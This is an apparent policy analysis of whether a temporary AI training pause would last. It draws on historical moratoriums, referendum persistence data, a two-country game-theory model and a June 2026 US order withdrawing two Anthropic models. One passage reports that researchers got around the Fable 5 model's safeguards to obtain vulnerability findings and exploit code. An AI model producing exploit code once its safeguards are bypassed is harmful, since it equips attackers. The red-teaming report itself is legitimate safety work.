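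The average length of a pause is therefore not enough to judge its danger. Suppose two pauses each have a 5% chance of ending in any given year. In the first, 4 percentage points come from an orderly decision and 1 from collapse. In the second, the figures are reversed. Both last twenty years on average and build up the same overhang, but the chance of ending in collapse, which releases the overhang without control, is 20% for the first and 80% for the second. AI Impacts advises anyone designing a compute limit to plan what will follow it, and suggests safety audits or a gradually rising limit.

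### Stopping chips and research as well

Many advocates of a long pause also reply that a well-made pause would prevent most of the overhang from building up. PauseAI supports halting relevant improvements in hardware, algorithms and the ways people run models. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore calls improving algorithms the most serious technical objection to a pause and says the rules should provide for monitoring them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes furthest by proposing to end the production of new AI chips and outlaw certain AI research and its publication.

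Limiting progress in chips and methods during the pause is a better answer to the overhang objection than making the pause permanent, because it works even if the pause ends. If chips and methods have hardly changed, lifting the pause would cause little sudden jump in capabilities, and governments that want to resume have less to fear. It would also keep catch-up time from shrinking in Gan's model, where it shrinks only because compute keeps growing.

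The reply depends on several things being true at once. The first is that governments can control the supply of chips. If Anyone Builds It notes that a few firms make all the most advanced chips, the most important being Taiwan's TSMC, and that these firms need a machine made only by the Dutch company ASML. Another country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. Existing chips are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them in monitored facilities, but concede that a country that broke the agreement might then be able to develop more advanced AI quickly. Destroying the chips and dismantling the factories could make that take a decade or more, but would also take away much of the AI people already use.

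Research is a harder problem. If Anyone Builds It puts the number of people with the skills to improve AI algorithms in the hundreds or low thousands, judging by the staff of the top companies, but says a cautious estimate could be much higher. The world has tens of millions of software engineers, and some of them could learn these skills. The plan also assumes that governments act before AI systems can do much of this research themselves, because such systems are easy to copy and need far fewer chips to run than to train. That assumption is less safe at the end of 2026 than it was in 2025, because AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research.

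A ban on research would also have to be nearly complete to keep the overhang small for decades. Suppose methods improve threefold every year without a ban. If a ban slowed this to threefold every two years, they would still improve about 59,000-fold in twenty years. If it slowed this to threefold every ten years, they would improve 9-fold. Progress can also come in sudden steps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A few people working privately could produce another such step without anyone needing to build a data centre until the pause ended.

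## Estimating how likely a temporary ban is to become a lasting one

In 2023 Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause, by his ten-year definition, at between 10% and 50%. The range is his personal judgement, not a calculation from past cases. It is also the overall chance that such a pause happens, whereas someone judging a proposed pause needs to know how likely it is to last once governments have adopted it. For example, suppose the overall chance of an indefinite pause is 30%. An adopted pause would then have a 50% chance of being indefinite if the chance of governments adopting any pause is 60%, and a 75% chance if it is 40%.

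Barnett saw three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could write a lasting ban into law from the start, because they fear AI as people now fear human cloning. They could impose a temporary halt and then extend it, as Germany did with nuclear power in 2011. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that nobody builds advanced AI even though it remains legal, which is roughly how he describes nuclear construction in the United States.

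### Eight halts that began as temporary

Barnett sorted past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. The table lists eight measures that began as temporary, including some he did not mention.

| Halt | Original term | Stated purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons tests by the US, UK and Soviet Union, 1958 | One year, later extended | To allow talks on a test ban | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |
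| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the hazards | To prevent the accidental release of dangerous organisms | Most work resumed under safety rules by 1976 |
| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | Review by 1990 | To protect whale stocks of uncertain size | Still in force |
| Human cloning in California, 1997 | Five years | To give the state time to study the issue | Legislators made the ban permanent in 2002 |
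| German nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | To review safety after the Fukushima accident | The oldest reactors never restarted, and the last ones closed in 2023 |
| Experiments making bird flu more transmissible, 2012 | 60 days | To allow a public discussion of the risks | Researchers resumed after a year |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | Until a new policy was ready | To assess risks and benefits | The government resumed funding in 2017 and halted it again in 2025 |
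| US trials of heritable embryo editing, December 2015 | One budget year | To keep regulators from approving such trials | Congress has kept renewing the ban |

Four of the eight bans have lasted for 11 years or more. Of the other four, scientists or governments deliberately ended three, and one collapsed. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate of how often temporary bans last. Even if they were a random sample of all temporary bans, the 95% confidence interval for the share that last would run from about 16% to 84%. They are not a random sample, because people who write about technology bans tend to remember the famous ones, and a moratorium that ends quietly after six months seldom becomes famous. The cases are more useful for understanding what keeps a halt going than for estimating how often halts last.

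### What kept four of them going

Germany is Barnett's main example of a temporary halt that governments extended. According to World Nuclear News' *A guide*, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium and shut the oldest reactors days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The moratorium was meant to allow a safety review, and an official commission reviewed all 17 German reactors and gave a reassuring verdict. The government still decided to close every one by the end of 2022, and in June parliament approved the plan by 513 votes to 79.

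Germany already had a plan for leaving nuclear power, which makes this case less surprising. In 2001, an earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed with the energy companies to limit the reactors' lifetimes to an average of 32 years. Merkel's coalition had extended those lifetimes only the year before Fukushima. The accident reopened a dispute that opponents of nuclear power had already won once, and they had a detailed policy ready to replace the moratorium. An AI pause would be more likely to follow this path if a bill for a permanent ban were already before the legislature when the pause came up for review. The Sanders-Casar bill would go further by enacting the pause and the permanent ban together.

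Germany's nuclear phase-out outlasted its public support. In June 2011, 54% of Germans thought the phase-out was right and 43% opposed it, according to polls for the broadcaster ARD reported by World Nuclear News. By April 2023, when the last three reactors closed, about 60% opposed it and 34% supported it. Russia had invaded Ukraine the year before and stopped supplying gas, which gave the government a strong reason to reconsider, but it delayed the last closures by only three and a half months. Even that delay followed months of sharp dispute within the coalition, according to *It is official*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW.

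Some Germans are still trying to reverse the decision. In March 2026 the far-right party AfD proposed restarting nuclear power, according to *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that in June a group of former plant managers and other experts told the government a restart was technically feasible and sensible. But workers have been dismantling the reactors, so a restart becomes more expensive every year.

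The whaling moratorium shows how a voting rule can keep a temporary ban in place. The International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that sets catch limits, voted 25 to 7 in 1982 to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. Its members also promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits. In 1994 the commission accepted its scientists' method for calculating catches that would not endanger a stock. Members then failed for more than a decade to agree on inspection rules, and by that time many of them opposed whaling on principle. Setting new catch limits takes a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries have never come close to winning. Japan's 2018 proposal for a partial return to commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27.

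Japan left the commission the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway had never accepted the moratorium and had resumed in 1993. Whether the moratorium has lasted therefore depends on whether we judge it by the rule, which is now forty years old, or by what countries actually do. The difference hardly matters for whales because three countries catch relatively few, but three countries training frontier models outside an AI treaty would defeat its purpose.

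Human cloning comes closest to Barnett's first route. After British scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, governments moved quickly against cloning people. A 1998 European treaty and a 2001 British law prohibit it outright. In the United States, a presidential advisory commission recommended a federal ban that would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, but Congress never passed one. California adopted a five-year moratorium and made it permanent before it expired.

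The American ban on heritable embryo editing, or changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants would inherit, is a clause in the yearly budget. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from even acknowledging an application for a trial involving such editing. The ban is more secure than its yearly expiry makes it look in the table, because members of Congress usually start from last year's text and few would hold up the whole budget over one clause. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Counting how many renewals a pause needs, as the earlier example with 29 of them did, can therefore make it look more fragile than it is. Renewal can become close to automatic if legislators attach the pause to a budget that has to pass, but it is less certain if they vote on the pause by itself.

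In 2015 Britain's parliament made an exception to its general ban on altering embryos, allowing clinics to replace faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The American clause blocks the same treatment. David Manheim described a similar kind of exception for AI when he argued that regulators could approve specific systems during a pause. Both countries have kept their general bans, so an exception for one safe use doesn't necessarily lead to wider permission.

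### How the other four ended

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments until they better understood the hazards. The following February, researchers at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982, patients could use insulin made by modified bacteria.

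The people who decided when to lift the recombinant DNA moratorium were largely the people who wanted to do the research. In contrast, most of the governments voting on whaling had no whaling industry, and hardly anyone in the legislatures that dealt with cloning wanted the technology. An AI pause that the laboratories imposed on themselves would resemble the recombinant DNA case, so it might be short. If a legislature had to lift the pause, the decision would rest with people who may gain little personally from lifting it.

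In January 2012, influenza researchers similarly announced a 60-day halt to experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They extended it to a year and then resumed the work. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding a wider group of gain-of-function studies, which make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous to learn how it might evolve. This halt covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It ended in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing such projects one by one.

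Many Americans came to suspect that gain-of-function research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy. Barnett counts the 2014 moratorium among those that governments quickly lifted, which was accurate when he wrote in 2023, but the 2025 order shows that a halt can return after a frightening event. An AI pause that ended early could also return after an accident.

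Barnett also lists the FDA's 2013 action against 23andMe, which sold genetic health reports to the public, among the halts that soon ended. The agency told the company to stop selling the reports until it had shown that its tests were reliable. The company could meet this requirement one product at a time, and the FDA approved one test in 2015 and reports on ten conditions in 2017.

The nuclear test moratorium doesn't belong among the lasting bans, where Barnett lists it because the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 later wrote a ban into international law. The moratorium had already failed by then. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring. The treaty also prohibited less than the moratorium had, because it allowed underground tests, which the United States, the Soviet Union and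 Britain used to develop weapons for decades.

The informal halt on testing, which would have slowed weapons development, lasted less than three years. Supporters of a long pause can take some comfort that its failure did not prevent a durable agreement two years later. But that agreement banned only the tests that spread radioactive fallout, which the military could do without.

### Rules strict enough to work as a ban

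The United States never banned new nuclear power stations, but its regulators issued no permit to start building one between 1978 and 2012, and total nuclear capacity has barely changed since about 1990. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, kept adding safety requirements, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. New requirements often forced companies to change plants already under construction, which raised costs and caused long delays. The first two reactors to go from permit to operation after that gap, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion.

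It is disputed how much regulation caused the halt in US nuclear construction. Utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Coal and later gas were also cheaper. Strict rules probably turned this slump into a halt of several decades, but market conditions contributed. AI companies have strong demand and plentiful money, so a lasting pause would depend more on regulation.

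The nuclear case is still relevant to an AI pause because the halt lasted 34 years without a vote or any single decision to make it that long. Politicians who wanted more nuclear power therefore had no single decision to reverse and had to change how an agency worked. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission so that it would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear energy, and in 2025 the president ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Existing plants kept supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity during the halt, which may have made it easier to tolerate. Most AI pause proposals would also leave existing models in use.

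### What close votes reveal about how long policies last

Case histories cannot show whether a policy lasts because it was adopted or because the original reasons for it persist. If a country still has a cloning ban after thirty years, the law may have survived through inertia, or people may dislike cloning as much as ever. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found a way to distinguish these explanations.

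He collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided by referendum since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote has almost the same support as one that wins 49.5%, so chance largely decides which of them becomes law. If the proposals that passed are much more often in force decades later, passing must be the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

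Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. If the policies that passed ended at a constant rate, that rate would be about 0.2% a year, far below even the 1% yearly chance of ending in the earlier table on overhang. Important policies lasted about as long as minor ones, and the pattern was similar across subjects and political leanings.

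Most of the change came in the first years and decades, when many losing proposals passed on a later attempt. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that campaigners for preserving land were similarly persistent. Places where a proposal barely failed later held, on average, about half a referendum more than places where one barely passed. If AI politics works like this, campaigners would often try again after a pause was narrowly defeated, while a narrow victory would usually settle the question for a long time.

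Several features of an AI pause make the comparison weaker. The referendums mostly created ordinary laws that stayed in force until someone repealed them, so the results apply better to a pause that continues by default than to one with a sunset clause. Freitas-Groff also found that policies persisted less if they affected many people directly, had received a lot of news coverage beforehand, or were easy to adjust, as taxes are. Proposals that failed in Congress often came back and passed in a weaker form. A pause based on a compute limit is very easy to adjust, because legislators could keep the law while raising the limit every few years until it restricted very little.

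### Why bans outlast the reasons for them

Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. Changing the law again would take another burst of attention, which seldom comes. He found no sign that voters came to like a policy because it was in force, or that policies created their own supporters. The German polls fit this account, since the phase-out continued after most of the public had turned against it.

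Psychologists and economists describe a related tendency, status quo bias, in which people prefer an existing arrangement to an alternative they would have judged equally good if choosing afresh. In politics, it can work by shifting the burden of proof. Supporters of a ban have to show that the technology is dangerous before the ban is adopted, but once it is in place, opponents have to show that the technology is safe, which could be very hard for advanced AI.

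An agency created to enforce a ban can also prolong it. Its staff, budget and expertise depend on the ban, and its officials will be among the first people legislators consult about lifting it. Those officials may support keeping the ban in good faith. Until recently, the leaders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were held responsible mainly for accidents, so extra caution was sensible for them even when it was expensive for everyone else. The federal department that the Sanders-Casar bill would create to write AI safety rules could end up in the same position.

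Officials also risk more blame for lifting a ban than for keeping it. If a technology kills a thousand people, everyone knows which minister allowed it, but if a thousand people die because a ban blocked a treatment it would have produced, nobody can identify the victims. This is the most plausible reason Merkel's government closed reactors that its own experts had judged safe. The effect would be stronger for AI, since many people asking for a pause believe that a mistake could kill everyone.

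Finally, some groups gain from a ban and will defend it. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear a slowdown would entrench the largest AI companies just as many others are trying to catch up. Leading companies might be comfortable with a pause for a while if they could keep selling their existing models without paying for the next training run. But a limit on capabilities would also let rivals catch up, and prices would then fall. The leaders would gain most from a pause that also kept rivals from catching up, which a simple cap on the largest training runs would not do. Freitas-Groff's results are another reason not to rely much on this mechanism.

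### Who would want to keep an AI pause

A pause on AI would start with many possible supporters. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections a month later and take control in January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

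None of those complaints is about losing control of superintelligence. Barnett warned in 2023 that people with other aims, such as protecting jobs or keeping things as they are, could take over a pause meant as a temporary safety measure. Suppose that 60% of voters support a pause, half because they fear a catastrophe and half because they fear losing their jobs. If researchers then show that the next generation of models is safe, the first half may be satisfied. The second half would have no reason to change their minds, because a safe model could still take their jobs. They would make up 30% of voters, which is too few to win a vote on their own but perhaps enough to block a change that needs a large majority.

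Job fears could also become a weaker source of support for a pause. If a pause held AI at its current level, employers would still spend years learning to use the models they have, and workers might see that the pause had not protected them. Some would then ask for restrictions on using AI and care less about a halt to training.

The election is weaker evidence for a lasting pause than the list of complaints suggests. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well, that the industry's groups had done poorly, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would still need President Trump's signature. Inertia would help keep a pause in place once it existed, but it currently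 works against creating one because supporters have to win every vote needed.

In the one recent American example of a government halt on AI, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). The halt stopped customers from using the models but did not stop training. Customers who lose a product they already use will complain at once. A halt on training takes away something nobody has used yet, so the pressure to lift it would come mainly from companies and investors, and more slowly from the public.

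### Whether investment would come back

The AI industry can fail to recover even after a ban is lifted. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay posted on the forum LessWrong in November, argues that this would be the usual result of a pause. It attributes AI progress to steady improvement in chips over the long run and rapid growth in investment in the short run. That investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. Investors pay for the next data centre because they expect the next model to earn more than the last, and a pause would break that expectation. Investment would then be difficult to restart, so the essay concludes that a pause would probably amount to an AI winter.

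An AI winter is a period in which funding for the field collapses. There have been two, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. After the second, neural networks, the approach behind today's models, took about twenty years to attract large sums. These precedents support the claim that funding can stay low for a long time, but both times investors left because AI did not work well enough. After a pause, they would know that it worked and that more compute had reliably made it better. Companies would also still be earning money from their existing models.

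Grace doubts that a stop would last extremely long, and compares the worry that it would to a person on fire refusing to let others put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. The comparison works well against the idea that humanity would abandon AI for good, but it is less convincing about delays of ten or twenty years. Delays that long would meet Barnett's definition, and damage to the industry could easily cause them.

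wolajacy's argument also conflicts with the overhang objection, although opponents of a pause use both. An investment collapse would leave less unused compute to cause a jump, while the money and chips that a large jump requires would also make restarting easy. An opponent can consistently say that either might happen. But the two dangers can't both be at their worst in the same pause, except where compute and methods built up for years before the money left.

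The effect on funding also depends on how long investors expect a pause to last. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted or delayed training in 2026 without a collapse in funding, because investors expected them to continue within weeks or months. Investors would have no such expectation during a pause with no end date. This makes wolajacy's argument strongest against an indefinite pause, while a pause with a believable restart date would avoid much of the damage.

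### Why the cases may mislead

Most of the lasting bans covered things few people badly wanted. By 1982 whaling was a small and shrinking industry. Human cloning has no obvious market, and couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually test their embryos instead of editing them. Germany could replace nuclear power with coal, gas, wind and imported electricity. These bans may have lasted because of inertia, or because there was little to gain from breaking them.

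In the two cases with the largest payoffs, however, the ban did not last. Nuclear testing mattered greatly to the armed forces, and that moratorium collapsed within three years. Recombinant DNA promised new medicines and a new industry, and scientists ended their moratorium within two years. Advanced AI would be worth far more to a country or company that broke a pause than anything in the table except perhaps nuclear weapons. This is a strong reason to put the chance of a lasting AI pause well below 50%, at least for a pause that has to bind rival states.

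Many of the lasting bans also needed no cooperation from abroad. Germany could close all its reactors while France kept its own running, and American nuclear construction stalled while China built dozens of reactors. A national pause on AI could stay in law just as long, but its duration would be the wrong measure of success if frontier training had moved to other countries.

In other respects the cases may understate how long an AI pause would last. Nobody thought that recombinant DNA might end the human species, and a government that believes this about AI has more reason to keep a pause in place. An AI pause may also be easier to enforce, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of firms, whereas a biologist can edit embryos with fairly ordinary equipment. The history covers only about fifty years, so it is fair evidence about a pause of one or two generations but almost none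 about a pause of several centuries.

The reply to the overhang objection is much stronger if a pause becomes more secure as it ages, and the eight halts fit this pattern surprisingly well. Four ended within about three years and two months, and the other four are still in force after at least 11 years. If an AI pause followed the same pattern, it would most likely either fail early, when little overhang had built up, or last a long time.

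That pattern has two possible explanations. Bans may grow stronger with age, as attention fades and people adapt. Or weak bans may fail early, in which case surviving for three years shows that a ban is strong but doesn't make it stronger. Forecasters don't need to know which explanation is right for whaling or cloning, because the reward for breaking those bans has stayed about the same or fallen. The difference matters for AI because the reward for restarting would grow with the overhang, so a pause that survived three years might still fail before its fifteenth.

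## Estimating the pressure to resume or to break the pause

### Tax havens and a much larger prize

Nearly every government would collect more revenue if all countries taxed capital at a reasonable minimum rate. But once most of them do, any country that undercuts the rest attracts foreign money, and tax havens have survived repeated international efforts to eliminate them. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that an AI pause would face the same problem with far more at stake. AI could do the work of people, so a country that broke the pause would in effect gain a huge workforce. Barnett thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. If governments can't stop one another from profiting as tax havens, he doubts they could maintain a pause for long without a world government.

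Growth on that scale would have no precedent. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries grew by 3% a year, the United States would have to grow by about 15% a year for ten years to produce more than all of them combined. A country that started with 1% of world output would have to grow by about 63% a year. China managed roughly 10% a year during its long boom. But much smaller gains would still be tempting. Two extra percentage points of growth would be worth around $600 billion to the United States in the first year alone.

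Tax cooperation has partly succeeded. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate, and dozens have since written this into law. The United States then negotiated an exemption from the main rules for its own multinationals. A tax agreement can survive such an exemption because it still raises money elsewhere, but an AI pause that exempted the leading developer would achieve very little.

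The more a country could gain by breaking the pause, the more reason others have to stop it. Governments tolerate tax havens partly because the havens cost them only money. A country whose economy was about to outgrow all of theirs combined would threaten their independence, and they might respond with sanctions, sabotage or force. Barnett himself warns that enforcing a pause on every country could mean war with those that refused to join, and he counts this as a reason not to try.

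### Which pressures would grow and which would fade

Investors would probably press hardest at the start. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the company has since applied to list its shares (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Much of that valuation is a bet on future models, so shareholders would fight a pause with no end date. After several years they would have written off their losses or moved their money, and the companies would depend more on the products they were still allowed to sell. If investment collapsed, as wolajacy expects, the lobby for resuming would shrink.

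Military pressure is more likely to grow. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that states associate AI with survival and that their armed forces fear being surprised by a rival. He notes that within a year of Washington restricting exports of advanced chips to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips that the controls were supposed to block. China had never agreed to those controls, so the case is weaker evidence of how a country would react to a restriction it had accepted. Still, military planners would keep studying what a rival could do with unused chips and better methods, both of which would increase every year. Bans last partly because voters and legislators can lose interest in them, but the job of intelligence agencies is to keep watching.

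Changes of government add a steady risk of withdrawal, which accumulates the longer a pause lasts. The United States joined the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018 under a new president. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice. A thirty-year pause would have to survive seven or eight American presidential elections, as well as changes of leadership in China. Carlsmith cites such withdrawals as one reason he doubts that governments could keep up a pause for several decades.

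People who are ill would have a strong claim to be heard, because AI might speed up cures for their diseases, but at first they would have no particular treatment to demand. American AIDS patients in the late 1980s could name the experimental drugs they wanted, and their protests helped push regulators to release drugs faster. Patients would be in a similar position during a pause if a country outside it began producing treatments with more advanced AI. Exempting narrow medical models would relieve some of this pressure, but only if those models could find most of what a general system would.

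Mistrust between the United States and China could grow or shrink during a pause. Amir asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not verify Beijing's compliance, and whether Beijing would stop while American firms were ahead. Ten years of inspections that found no violations would make both governments more confident. Without inspections, each would have ten years of rumours about the other, and a secret project would need less and less time to succeed.

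As a pause aged, domestic pressure to end it would therefore tend to ease, except for the patients' claims, but pressure from rivalry between countries would tend to build. A national law that survived its first few years could be fairly secure at home and still be abandoned because of something a rival country did.

### A game between two countries

Unlike a tax haven, a country that broke an AI pause might be risking its own destruction, which could change its calculations. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) illustrates this with an example of two rival countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If your rival builds it first, the risk of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither country rushes, the risk falls to 10%,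 and otherwise the world order lies somewhere between those two outcomes.

Carlsmith leaves open how much each country values these outcomes. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 100 points to you, a world led by your rival 50, a shared order 75, and extinction 0. Suppose also that each country has an even chance of winning if both rush. The table gives your average score for each combination of choices, first with Carlsmith's risks and then for a government that thinks the risks are a tenth as large.

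| What the two countries do | Your score with Carlsmith's risks (50%, 60%, 10%) | Your score if the risks are a tenth as large (5%, 6%, 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 68 | 74 |
| You rush, your rival holds back | 50 | 95 |
| You hold back, your rival rushes | 20 | 47 |
| Both rush | 35 | 71 |

With Carlsmith's risks, each country does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back gives a payoff of 68 and rushing gives 50. If the rival rushes, rushing gives 35 and holding back gives 20. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both countries holding back and both rushing are each stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone, but both rushing is much worse.

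People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. The right-hand column is one such game. A government that believes those lower risks scores 95 instead of 74 by rushing while its rival waits, and 71 instead of 47 by rushing when its rival does. It needs only doubt about the danger to rush, not hostile intentions. One doubtful government is enough to start the race, because its rival, expecting it to rush, then has reason to rush as well, even if the rival accepts Carlsmith's higher figures.

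Two countries that accept the higher figures can still fail to cooperate if neither can check on the other. With the scores above, holding back is the better choice if a country thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival is doing the same. This threshold is low because rushing is so dangerous. Carlsmith adds that expectations can be self-fulfilling, since a government that announces that its rivals will obviously cheat gives them a reason to do so.

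Inspections can help even when one government doubts the risk. If its rival would discover a breach early enough to restart on equal terms, the doubtful government could not rush alone for long, and breaking the pause would lead to a race. It would score 71 from that race and 74 from keeping the pause, so it would have a slight reason to comply. But if it were ahead and expected to win three races out of four, it would score 83 from racing, and no amount of inspection would make it want a pause. Carlsmith describes this situation as worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because such a government would not even want an agreement in which everyone slowed down. The leading country is most likely to reason this way. At the end of 2026 that is the United States, so doubts about the risk matter more in Washington than in Beijing.

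Hatred of the rival can have the same effect as doubt about the danger of AI. If you valued a world led by your rival at less than about 11 points, and a shared order at halfway between that and your own victory, you would do better by rushing even with Carlsmith's risk estimates. American officials who regard permanent Chinese dominance as nearly as bad as extinction are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, however seriously they take that danger.

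The game can also become safer than a stag hunt. If both countries built superintelligence and their safety efforts failed independently, humanity would survive only if both efforts succeeded, which has a 20% chance on Carlsmith's figures. Joining the race would then bring a country about 15 points, less than the 20 it would get from letting its rival race alone, so it would hold back whatever the rival did.

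A long pause would change these numbers, partly for the worse. Researchers would use the time to make superintelligence safer, so your own risk in building it would fall. Once it dropped below about a third, you would gain by rushing while your rival waited. Even if waiting longer would remove the risk completely, you would gain by rushing once your risk fell below 25%. The exact thresholds depend on the invented scores, but the pattern holds widely. Successful safety research could therefore make a pause less stable while breaking it still carried a one-in-four chance of extinction.

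### When the US government withdrew two models

Governments have never tested a pause on frontier training, but an episode in June 2026 gives some evidence of how quickly opposition to a halt can form. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

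On Friday 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

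Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that the pause AI safety experts had long called for might have happened. He reasoned that if the government extended the order to every laboratory, frontier models would become unprofitable to develop, and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. But the order concerned the deployment of two finished models. It did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones, and customers could still use the company's older models.

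Opponents organised within two days. On Sunday a group of security experts wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 signatories by Monday morning, including chief executives, investors and well-known researchers. By Tuesday there were more than 100, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best tools away from people defending computer systems, and that China's models were only months behind America's.

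The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. It had also promised to let officials test its most advanced future models before release.

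Because the government obtained these concessions, nobody can say how much the letter shortened the halt. The order also applied only to Anthropic, while its competitors kept selling their models, so the company had more reason to settle quickly than it would during a pause that bound everyone. Nineteen days is also too short to show whether opposition would have faded. Two details are still useful for judging a longer pause. People raised the argument about China almost at once, even though the measure did not slow American research in any obvious way. The first users to regain access were American companies and agencies, including parts of the government that had imposed the order. If a government made the same exception during an international training pause and let its own security agencies resume first, it would be breaking the agreement.

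Foreign governments also noticed that Washington could switch off a model they relied on. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that this gives other nations a strong incentive to develop frontier models of their own. If they do, a later pause will need more signatories to be effective.

### Pausing first, and resuming if nobody follows

Amodei's position in December 2026 has the difficulty of a stag hunt, in which everyone may be willing to hold back and still wait for someone else to begin. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that, a week after calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, he said he would support a global one if outsiders could verify it and China took part. He opposed a pause by only Anthropic or only the American industry. According to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026),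 he thought a verifiable global pause was very unlikely, and even less likely to last, but still worth attempting.

Irving defends a conditional pause, in which one company stops and resumes if nobody follows, which limits what that company can lose. The company might halt only frontier training runs, or smaller-scale capabilities research as well. It would set these terms itself, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and could refine them later with any companies or countries that joined.

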